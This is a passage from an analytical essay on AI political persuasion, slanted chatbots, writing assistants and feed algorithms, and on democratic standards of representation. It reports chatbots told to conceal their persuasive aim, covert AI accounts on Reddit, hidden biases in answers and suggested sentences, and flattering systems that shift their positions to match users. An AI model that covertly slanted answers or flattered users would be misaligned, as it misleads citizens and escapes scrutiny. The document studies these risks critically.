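The label made no meaningful difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, correctly said so afterwards. People who read the instructions did learn something new: which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it was supposed to hide its aim. They argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

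It isn't clear which part of the disclosure mattered. Learning that the chatbot was instructed to conceal its purpose may have put people off more than learning the purpose itself. If so, an honest campaign would lose less by disclosing its aims, since it would have no concealment to admit. A campaign might also publish false instructions, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

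*Just the Facts* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with theirs. Telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 9.1 points among people who were warned and by roughly 11 points in the standard version of the conversation. But the estimate was uncertain enough that the warning could have reduced the effect by about six points, which is more than half. The two studies may therefore differ less than they appear to.

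Some warnings are about the AI's political bias. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about one of their economic beliefs that contradicted the consensus among economists, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

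Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. The warning worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans.

People who saw the strongest version of the warning wrote more and argued more, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had thought they might pay less attention. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) could explain why this would make them harder to persuade. Tomaino and his colleagues told some participants that they were talking to a person and others that they were talking to an AI, although an AI wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change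 its mind, and were persuaded more. A warning may therefore work by giving people a reason to argue.

However, this difference between human and AI partners doesn't appear in every study. When Chen and colleagues had a chatbot present itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others, it persuaded both groups equally. The topics may explain the different results. Tomaino gives the best time of day to exercise as an example from his studies, whereas Chen and colleagues used immigration, and people may be ready to defend their views on immigration whether they think they're talking to a human or an AI.

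A short general warning can also help people resist AI persuasion. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants saw such a warning before an AI tried to change their attitudes or beliefs. One experiment added information about the AI's specific motives. Requiring a warning would take a regulator much less work than checking every campaign's instructions. But participants saw the warning only once, and people may stop noticing one that appears before every conversation.

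All of these measures can also protect people from good arguments. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was told to be truthful and defended what most economists believe, so the warning made people more likely to keep a mistaken belief. Politicians can therefore use such warnings to protect their own influence. President Trump has often called AI "woke", and a supporter who believes him may be less open to an accurate correction from a chatbot, including one about something Trump has said. In that case, the accusation of bias acts as an elite cue about which sources to trust and makes the leader's other cues harder to challenge.

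### Missing effects or hidden ones

AI has out-argued champion debaters in experiments, and any campaign or intelligence agency can use it. Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, its results should be visible by now, and he finds none. The campaigns that spent the most on AI-made advertisements did badly in the midterms, hardly anyone answered AI texts, and foreign propaganda operations that used ChatGPT attracted little attention. He argues that persuasion is easier in experiments because participants have volunteered their time, may not hold their views strongly, and trust the AI by default.

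Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion in Simon (2026), *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He accepts that AI can change people's minds but calls this the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, for good purposes as well as bad.

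The election results are weaker evidence than Tadepalli suggests. He reasons that effective AI advertising would have produced a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed, whereas the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls would already have included the effect of any advertisement that ran before them. A four-point error is also large enough to hide a one-point gain for the Republicans, and nobody knows how they would have done without the advertisements. Still, the results make it unlikely that AI-made advertisements gave them a very large late advantage.

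The text campaign shows that an AI can fail to get an audience, but not how persuasive this one was to the few people who did talk to it. Tadepalli would probably agree, since he writes in his essay's subtitle that AIs "can't make you listen".

His evidence on propaganda comes from OpenAI's reports on covert operations that used its models. In the first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread to real audiences. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and an operation that replies to its own posts may be easier to catch than one that real people have joined. But an operation that had changed millions of minds would be harder to hide, because people would repeat its claims and journalists could trace them.

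Covert AI persuasion has worked in at least one real online community. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. Users award a delta to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' write-up of the project, cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. The researchers had not obtained permission from the people they tested, and they dropped the study after a backlash.

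This case is consistent with Simon's argument about attention, because people visit that forum to hear the other side. But it is hard to reconcile with a claim that AI persuades nobody outside paid experiments. Some everyday activities, such as asking for counterarguments or looking up a ballot measure, put people in much the same position as participants in a survey experiment.

One reply to Tadepalli is that slow or covert influence would be hard to detect. If a widely used chatbot leaned slightly in one direction with everyone, researchers would have no unaffected users for comparison. People who never use chatbots would be a poor substitute, since they probably differ from users in age, education and interest in politics. If opinion drifted by a point or two a year, pollsters could not separate the chatbot's effect from those of news, prices and party leaders. Researchers had the same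 difficulty working out whether presidents had shaped the opinions they seemed to follow.

In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute lists reports of extremist groups using AI for recruitment and of influence operations using it to produce content in many languages. The institute notes that such examples don't show how effective the influence is. The same is true of failures like those Tadepalli describes.

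But the fact that an influence is hard to detect is not evidence that it exists. People could defend almost any theory of hidden manipulation that way. Anyone who believes in slow influence should be able to say what would count against it, and Kalla's result does to some extent. His chatbot worked covertly over eight weeks, and randomisation provided the comparison group that ordinary polls lack. If the chatbot had moved users' views on the policy by five or ten points on a 0–100 scale, Kalla would almost certainly have detected it.

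Large effects therefore look unlikely, both from AI campaigning in 2026 and from a few weeks of covert argument on an issue that people rarely bring up. Effects of about a point remain possible, as does a gradual build-up over years. To reliably detect a true effect of 0.034 standard deviations, an experiment comparing two equal groups would need roughly 13,500 people in each, or perhaps half as many if it adjusted for their earlier opinions. Few academic researchers could recruit that many people and follow them for a year. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do it easily, and might then be the only one to know how much its chatbot had changed users' opinions.

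## Influence through the design of chatbots, writing tools and feeds

Kalla's covert chatbot could argue about a policy only when a user mentioned it. Other products don't depend on the user raising the subject. A social media feed ranks posts every time someone opens it, and a writing assistant suggests words while a person is still working out what to say.

Chatbots, writing tools and feeds can influence opinion without making false statements or arguing openly for a position. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about a proposed cap on rents. The answer can mention that caps help people stay in their homes, that they may discourage building, or both. It can describe the policy as protecting tenants or as restricting landlords. If she then uses the chatbot to write to her councillor, it can suggest a next sentence for or against the cap. Each answer may be accurate, and its omissions may be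 reasonable, since no answer can include everything. A slant would show up only as a pattern across many users' answers, which individual users don't see.

### Slanted answers to ordinary questions

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral, and nobody told participants that it might be biased. In one task, they learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that makes divorce harder. They mostly used the model like a search engine. In about 81% of opening questions, they asked what the subject was, and only about 6% of participants wanted the model's opinion.

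Participants' views still shifted toward the bias of the model they used. On policies that conservatives usually favour, Democrats who used the conservative model became more supportive than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal model became less supportive. In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services, and nearly half asked the model for an opinion. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0 points.

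On policies that liberals usually favour, the neutral model moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, so it was not a clean baseline. Making the model openly liberal had no detectable further effect. The problem of prior opinion arises here too, because researchers can compare one slant with another but have no chatbot without slant from which to learn what people would otherwise have concluded.

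Designers can slant a chatbot's sources as well as its wording. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect that side's outlook. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted political headlines, questioned a chatbot about them and rated them again.

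Both chatbots raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even among people who didn't share the chatbot's political slant. A fact-checker with partisan sources can therefore still be useful. But participants also changed their ratings when the chatbot's verdict was wrong or inconclusive, so they did not reliably tell good checks from bad ones.

### Suggested sentences

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to favour one side, and could accept the suggestions word by word.

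People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in any given sentence that it was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explained some of this, since the assistant had more influence on people who finished quickly. But the two assistants also shifted people's opinions, by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers.

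Only 10% of people whose views the assistant supported, and 30% of those whose views it opposed, said its suggestions were unbalanced. Jakesch and colleagues call the effect "latent persuasion" because a model's bias toward one opinion may be hidden from its users and even its developers. The bias may also be unintended.

Several of the same researchers ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised tests in schools, and suggestions in favour of the tests moved their opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. That is about 12 points out of 100, as large a shift as in many of the openly persuasive conversations.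 Another group read a list of the same arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less, so new information can't be the whole explanation.

Copying can't explain the shift in opinion either, because the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions also moved. They may have inferred their opinion from what they had just written, or brought their opinion into line with it. Or the suggestions may have brought one side's reasons to mind shortly before the survey, which would be the sampling stage of Zaller's model. In that case, the effect should fade quickly. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

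In the second experiment, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, some people learned about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the effect. A warning of political bias did make ChatGPT less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where people could argue back. Warnings may have helped less with autocomplete because people see a few words at a time and have no opponent to argue with.

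Writing tools can also change what politicians hear without changing anyone's mind. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political proposals as a rating, notes or a draft, which an AI turned into a finished paragraph. The researchers asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they left 77% of the paragraphs unchanged, and most edits were minor. Many of the unchanged paragraphs may have been accurate, but people may also approve wording that is firmer or milder than their own view. If a constituent sends a legislator a letter written this way, confirming that she exists and approved the text would not reveal the difference.

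### What X's ranking did to opinion

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, while the algorithmic feed reordered these posts and added others. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run a field experiment without the company's help. They paid active American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

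About three-quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The study therefore contained two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off.

| Opinion | Effect of switching the algorithm on, in percentage points | Effect of switching it off, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
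| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on are unlikely to be due to chance, but the effects of switching it off could easily be. Across all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). This shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Switching the algorithm on did not detectably change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

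Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts 3% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched to the algorithm also started following more conservative activists. This could explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, since users kept following the accounts they had already found and seeing their posts. It could also explain why a large study during the 2020 election found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones.

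Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed differ from those who kept the default, and react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

If the first explanation is right, switching an influence off does not reveal what people thought before it. A researcher could remove the algorithm, see no change and estimate k to be near zero, even though the algorithm had already changed users' opinions and which accounts they followed.

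The effect of switching the algorithm on is more than three times Kalla's estimate of 0.034 standard deviations for a covert chatbot over a similar period. That estimate is imprecise, so the true effects could be equal. But a feed has wider reach, because it shows political posts to people who have not asked about politics.

### Changing the instructions

A feed can be slanted without its owner intending it. Earlier research cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. An algorithm that promotes posts with many replies could favour one side because that side's activists write more provocative posts. To show that someone deliberately steered a feed, one needs evidence of what they did as well as what users saw.

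In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok's output clearly changed, but this doesn't show that any reader's opinion changed. The instruction was also so crude that users noticed its effect almost at once.

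In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested AI systems with scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk and then asked about subjects such as abortion. xAI's Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives. The average position was about the same in both versions, so an ordinary test for bias would have missed the change. This shift fits xAI's stated political aims, but outsiders can't tell whether it came from training, instructions or filters, or whether anyone planned it.

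Governments can put pressure on AI companies as customers. An executive order President Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. The order covers only the models agencies buy, but a company might change its public models too, because maintaining one model is cheaper than maintaining two. To test this, researchers would have to compare public chatbots' answers from before and after the order and account for other changes to the models.

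China regulates chatbots' answers directly. Since August 2023, its rules have required AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". When The Guardian tested the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, it would not discuss the 1989 killings in Tiananmen Square. There is little doubt that the government's demands shape what chatbots say, but the effect on Chinese opinion is hard to separate from that of other censorship in the country.

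Chatbots can also refuse political questions selectively when no government has published a rule. Timoneda cites research in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English, so Russian speakers got less information. The difference could reflect political pressure, a company's caution or weaker performance in Russian.

### Websites written for chatbots

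A group that can't change a chatbot's instructions can try to change what the chatbot finds online. A team led by Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, built nine websites to make AI systems portray Israel more favourably, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). The team simulated which material chatbots such as ChatGPT were most likely to use and wrote the sites to match.

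Attempts to change chatbots' answers by building such sites can fail. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. Popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories that foreign states had spread. The AI summaries above search results did less well, but they also pushed back more often than not. These results are reassuring about lies, which a chatbot can check against other sources, but less so about a website whose statements are all true and all favour one side.

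American campaigns are trying to influence chatbots too. The political news outlet NOTUS reports that two senior analysts from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign have built a tool that records the answers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT give about candidates in each state and the sources they use. Campaigns have also begun to expand the question-and-answer pages and policy positions on their websites.

Campaigns have some reason to think they can influence chatbots' answers by rewriting their websites. A study covered in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots mostly cited news coverage, but that explainers, including party platforms and campaign websites, were among the strongest sources. Chatbots were also more likely to reproduce a party's case coherently when the party had framed the issue consistently. But a consistent party may also get clearer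 news coverage, so the study doesn't show how much a campaign gains by rewriting its website.

The stakes are higher when people ask a chatbot how to vote. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) quotes an expert who finds chatbots "surprisingly willing" to recommend and rank candidates. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, also reports that chatbots recommend candidates, and that they get facts about voting wrong. In a test of four chatbots, nearly 36% of answers to election questions contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Most such errors are probably not attempts to win votes, but a voter who misses an accidental error about a candidate would probably miss a deliberate one too.

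### Politicians and AI companies

A party leader who shapes public opinion at least claims to represent the people he persuades, and they can vote him out. An AI company does not claim to represent its users, who can only stop using its products. It also has its own political interests. WYSU (2026) reported that groups tied to the industry put large sums into the 2026 midterms, hoping to influence AI regulation.

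Politicians can get a company's help by hiring it, as campaigns do for AI text messages (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). A government can also use contracts or the threat of regulation. A company may also help because its owner wants the same side to win. Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, about a year after the experiment on X. If the feed still had a conservative slant by then, it would have helped the candidate he supported, even if nobody had adjusted it for that purpose.

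A company can also affect policy without any politician's cooperation. In the earlier example, where policy was 0.6 × stated opinion + 0.4 × the elite's position, a company that moved public opinion by five points would move policy by three. The government would only be responding to its citizens. A company can gain more by changing public opinion when the government follows the polls more closely.

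Political opponents can usually hear a leader's speech and answer it. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, point out that conversations with AI are private, so rivals have no shared forum for challenging a systematic bias. They also worry that if many people rely on a few similar models, public agreement may come to reflect the models' tendencies more than shared evidence. Like the polling errors Druckman describes, a bias that everyone gets from the same source would not cancel out across large numbers of people.

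### Flattery as a limit on steering

A company that wanted everyone to hold the same opinion would have to overcome chatbots' tendency to agree with users. In Timoneda's study of six AI systems and 7,500 conversations, every system adapted to users' views on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The systems differed much more on abortion. Google's Gemma refused to take a position in all 900 of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took one in 93% of its answers and adjusted it to the user.

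On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 6.8 for users who had revealed nothing about themselves, 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives. The default answer was 1.8 points above the midpoint of the scale, about as far as the answers shifted to suit strong liberals (1.6 points up) or strong conservatives (2.0 points down).

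When a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with them, it becomes harder to convert opponents, but a slant applied to all users can still shift average opinion. Suppose half of a chatbot's users rate their support for a new tax at 70 out of 100 and half rate it at 30. Flattery moves each group two points further from the middle, and the slant moves everyone one point towards the tax. Supporters end up at 73 and opponents at 29. Opponents are now more hostile to the tax, but average support has risen from 50 to 51, as it would have without the flattery.

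There is a little evidence that agreeable chatbots change fewer minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33% for one that reinforced their view and 31% for a balanced one. The study had only 83 participants, and the difference between the disagreeing and reinforcing chatbots could be due to chance.

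Companies can also decide how much their chatbots flatter people. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it had become too agreeable. In Timoneda's study, five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whatever the user's politics, so developers can evidently limit how much a chatbot adapts to its users on subjects they consider settled. A company that treated a contested policy as settled could make its chatbot present the company's view to every user in the same way.

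Users may respond to an obvious slant by going elsewhere. He and colleagues cite preliminary research suggesting that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over Perplexity, a more neutral chatbot, for fact-checks. If people choose chatbots the way many choose newspapers, a company with an open slant will mostly reach those who already agree with it. It could keep more of the users who disagree by making the slant too slight to notice, and most people in the writing experiments missed even a strong slant.

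## Standards for democratic control that allow for shaped preferences

When a company's slanted chatbot shifts public opinion and the government follows the polls, citizens get what they asked for, but the company has more influence on the outcome than any of them. Explaining what, if anything, is wrong with this requires a standard of democratic control that doesn't assume citizens knew what they wanted before politics began.

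### Leaders who create their own constituencies

*Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) argues that researchers created much of the difficulty themselves. They expect governments to respond to preferences that voters already hold, so when they find that those preferences depend on context, they begin to doubt that voters are competent. Disch would instead drop the expectation, because she thinks representatives always help to create the groups they speak for. For example, people who look after elderly parents may not think they share a political interest until a party promises an allowance for "carers". They can then organise, compare the offer with what they need and complain that it is too small.

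In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch describes a tension between people's desire to control their representatives and their desire for creativity from them. Complete control would give people a delegate who does only what they would have done themselves, whereas a creative representative can do things for them that they had not thought to ask for.

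Disch proposes judging representation by its reflexivity, which is roughly how well a political system encourages people to question the claims leaders make on their behalf and gets their objections back to those leaders. Two governments could match public opinion equally well and still differ in this respect. For example, in one country, independent carers' groups can tell the ruling party that carers need respite care more than an allowance, and the party has to answer them. In the other, the ruling party funds the only carers' group, so carers have no independent group through which to object.

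Disch also looks at which conflicts leaders bring into politics and which they keep out. A party that campaigns on immigration may divide low-paid workers who would have been on the same side in an argument about wages. The choice of issue can affect what these workers demand even if nobody deceives them. In *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, she argues that biases in the system itself are a deeper fault in American democracy than its greater attention to the rich. If she is right, the dispute between Gilens and Enns covers only part of the problem, because both study proposals that had already made it into a survey.

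The main objection is that this leaves too little basis for holding leaders to account. A leader who creates a constituency and then satisfies it seems bound to succeed. If people have no wants before they are represented, it is also hard to explain why one way of mobilising them is worse than another, or why some attempts fail, as Bill Clinton's did on health care.

A defender of Disch can reply that leaders activate wants and identities that partly exist already, and that leaders and the public influence each other. One can then judge how inclusive and open the process was without knowing what people wanted before it. This answers the objection reasonably well but somewhat weakens the theory, because if people had some wants of their own, a leader can betray those wants, and responsiveness becomes relevant again.

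In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg uses "reflexivity" differently, to mean how well institutions resist capture by one class, group or individual. He defends democracy as the least dangerous political order available, and this defense doesn't require estimating what people thought before leaders influenced them. But several factions could share power, with none dominant, and still ignore most citizens. Bagg's standard would be more reliable for detecting a takeover than for detecting this kind of neglect.

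### Educating voters and manipulating them

Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, compares four ways in which legislators represent people:

- In promissory representation, they make promises at an election and keep or break them.
- In anticipatory representation, they do what they expect voters to approve of at the next election.
- In gyroscopic representation, they follow their own principles and common sense.
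- In surrogate representation, they act for people outside their own district.

Only promissory representation fits the usual picture of voters giving instructions. Mansbridge considers all four forms of representation legitimate, but argues that the newer three need different standards, most of which concern the quality of deliberation across the whole political system.

Shaped preferences matter most in anticipatory representation, where a legislator who will face the voters in two years can spend that time changing their minds. Mansbridge asks whether the legislator educates voters or manipulates them. Education brings voters closer to their enlightened preferences, meaning what they would want with full information and adequate deliberation. Manipulation takes them away from what is in their interests.

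Suppose a government persuades 15% of voters that the pension age must rise. It has educated these voters if its figures are right and they would still agree after studying the figures, but it has manipulated them if it invented the figures and they would not have agreed otherwise. The fraction k from the earlier formula would not distinguish the two cases.

Disch replies that people's interests are politically disputed. Two voters can understand the pension figures perfectly and still disagree about how many years of leisure are worth a given tax rise. Someone has to decide what counts as full information, and that person can influence the answer. James (2015), in *Constituency Deliberation*, goes further and argues that it is empirically impossible to tell legitimate education from illegitimate manipulation.

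That seems too strong. One doesn't need a theory of interests to see that the Bush administration's claims about Saddam Hussein and the attacks of 11 September 2001 misled people. But James has a good point about ordinary campaigning, where most statements are true and the slant comes from what the campaigner leaves out. Enlightened preferences are most useful as a standard in cases like the Bush administration's claims, where it was already easy to see that people were misled.

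Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, offers a related standard, that policy should respond to considered public opinion rather than raw preferences. Citizens must form that opinion by arguing with one another, so a government may not act on its own estimate of what they would think after reflection. Lafont warns that there are "no shortcuts to make a political community better than its members". She takes Gilens and Page's results as evidence that the United States fails even this more complex standard, although Enns's later work makes that inference less secure.

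Lafont understands participation broadly. Mansbridge notes with approval that it can include having one's view recorded in an opinion poll, as long as politicians take the poll into account. This makes shaped opinion a more serious matter, because if answering a poll counts as participation, someone who has changed a million people's answers has participated far more than any of them.

### Why opinions deserve respect whatever their origin

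Theorists have other reasons for not using responsiveness as their standard. Scudder and Grillos mention that citizens disagree, so a policy can respond to some of them only by disappointing others, and that public opinion can rest on misinformation. In *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory*, the political theorist Andrew Sabl calls theorists' reasons sound and commonsensical. He advises researchers who find that policy follows the wishes of the wealthy to explain why this is troubling under several theories of democracy, not only one that treats responsiveness as the ideal.

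He also advises the theorists to show more respect for citizens' existing opinions, "however imperfect the social and political circumstances in which they originate". In a short summary of the article, Sabl (2015) adds that some difference between the two groups is legitimate, because people who measure politics need an agreed definition of what they are measuring, which people who study political values will always find too simple.

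A voter whom a leaflet persuaded to support a law still has to live under it, so her opinion is a good reason for a government to act, even if it is poor evidence that she was in control. Respecting such opinions can reward whoever shaped them. A party could spend heavily on persuasion in the spring and demand respect for the people's wishes in the autumn. But if a suspicious origin disqualified an opinion, almost no one's would count, because everyone has learned their politics from someone. Officials or experts would then have to decide whose views were authentic, which would give them more power than the party had.

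Scudder and Grillos would assess responsiveness and also "uptake", which is whether officials listened to people and considered their views fairly. This helps to distinguish people whom officials ignored from people who had a fair hearing and lost. They cite experimental evidence that Americans respond as favourably to being heard by their representatives as to getting the policy they want. That is encouraging for people who lose after a fair hearing, but it also gives politicians an incentive to look attentive. AI systems that text voters and record their concerns make this easy. Researchers would therefore have to measure uptake by finding out what officials did with those concerns, not by asking whether voters were satisfied.

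### Citizens as editors

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people are free when nobody has unchecked power over them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that even a kindly master dominates his slaves, because nothing prevents him from becoming cruel. By the same reasoning, a government that happens to do what citizens like still dominates them unless they can effectively contest its decisions.

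Pettit compares the people's role in elections to an author's and their role in contestation to an editor's. An editor has power over a sentence she didn't write if she can strike it out. This standard allows for shaped preferences, since leaders may originate every policy and still be under control. Pettit requires the government to give reasons, so that people have something to dispute. People also need a channel for their complaints, such as an ombudsman, a court or a public protest, and someone suitable to hear them.

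James thinks that contestation, like competition between elites, fails as a standard for legitimate representation. One difficulty is that people challenge only what they have come to see as wrong, so a fully successful campaign would meet no objections even if people were free to raise them. James accepts that leaders will act strategically and proposes to limit the damage by giving constituents more room to respond to what representatives claim about their interests.

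Pettit's defenders can answer that contestation doesn't need a majority. If a government wins over 95% of the public with a false claim about hospital waiting times, one statistician with access to the records and a right to a hearing may be enough to expose it. This reply works well for public claims but less well for a slight slant in private chatbot conversations, because the statistician wouldn't know there was anything to contest.

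### From standards to tests

A researcher could turn these ideas into four tests: whether policy follows changes in opinion that elites did not cause, whether rivals can reach equally large audiences, whether citizens can reverse a policy, and whether opinion survives exposure to opposing arguments.

**Independent changes in opinion.** The first test needs an event that changes what citizens want without leaders' influence. In the earlier example of a government that takes polls seriously, a researcher could use such an event to estimate the weight the government puts on stated opinion (0.6), but not the share of citizens' own change of mind that reaches policy (0.3). That share matters more for democratic control, but the researcher usually can't calculate it because polls show only stated opinion.

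Economists call the use of such an event the instrumental variables method. It works only if the event affects policy solely through public opinion. Few events meet this condition, because ministers see the same news as voters and quickly tell people what it means. The test also covers only changes in opinion, so a government could respond to every independent shift after choosing the opinion the public started with.

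One standard is that competing sides should have comparable reach. Chong and Druckman's experiments suggest that strong competing arguments roughly cancel out when the same people hear both. A test of this standard can therefore count how many people each side reached, and how often. At least for leaflets and television, this is easier than measuring the effect on people's opinions. But equal reach does little good if all the main parties agree, or if none of them mentions an option that many people would prefer. Unequal reach is also not always unfair, since one side may have more volunteers because more people agree with it.

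**Reversal.** A researcher can also ask how long a majority that had changed its mind would need to undo a policy, and how difficult that would be. This test doesn't require estimating prior opinion.

Some American states let opponents of a new law force a referendum on it. Matsusaka (2024) examined 4,192 votes that legislators cast on 33 state laws that were later challenged this way. He calculated both congruence and responsiveness for these votes, and found that responsiveness was an unreliable guide to congruence.

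For example, suppose that support for a law is 20% in one group of districts, 30% in a second and 40% in a third, and that 60%, 80% and 100% of their legislators vote for it. Legislators are highly responsive, since each 10-point increase in support raises the share voting yes by 20 points. But a majority opposes the law in every district, and if the groups are the same size, only 20% of legislators vote the way their district wants. The correlation between support and votes would make these legislators look good, even though a referendum would repeal their law.

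Laws that opponents choose to challenge are not typical, however, and voters in a referendum hear campaigns too. Replacing a government is the more common way to reverse a policy, but it doesn't always work. Lafont's example is Greece in 2015, where voters elected a party that opposed austerity and got the same policies anyway. If nobody uses a right of reversal, people may be content with the policy, or someone may have persuaded them to be content with it.

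**Opposing arguments.** A researcher can test whether an opinion survives criticism by showing a random group of supporters the best case against the policy. Either result is hard to interpret. In Druckman's health care experiment, people who had reread one argument for weeks rejected the opposing one, so an opinion can survive because of repetition. People may also abandon a good opinion because of a clever but misleading argument. A fairer test would also let people hear the replies, check the facts and take their time.

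### Deliberative polling

The political scientist James Fishkin developed such a method, the deliberative poll, in the 1980s. It is meant to show what a representative sample of the public would think if people had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. The steps are as follows:

1. A random, representative sample of citizens answers questions about some policies.
2. They receive briefing materials that the organisers have vetted for balance.
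3. They discuss the policies in small groups and put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
4. They answer the original questions again.

Average opinion often changes substantially, and participants learn a measurable amount about the subject. On polarised issues that are more about complicated policy than identity, the two sides may also move closer together. According to Scudder and Grillos, organisers have tried the method in Brazil, Denmark, Uganda and China as well as in the United States. They think it helps citizens form better-informed preferences and gives policymakers a clear account of those preferences.

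A deliberative poll is probably the best available estimate of enlightened preferences, because it replaces a theorist's guess with real people's answers. But the organisers choose the experts and the briefing materials, and participants may give way to one another for reasons that have little to do with the arguments. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that people who started with more extreme views tended to move towards their group's average. Either good arguments or politeness could explain this pattern.

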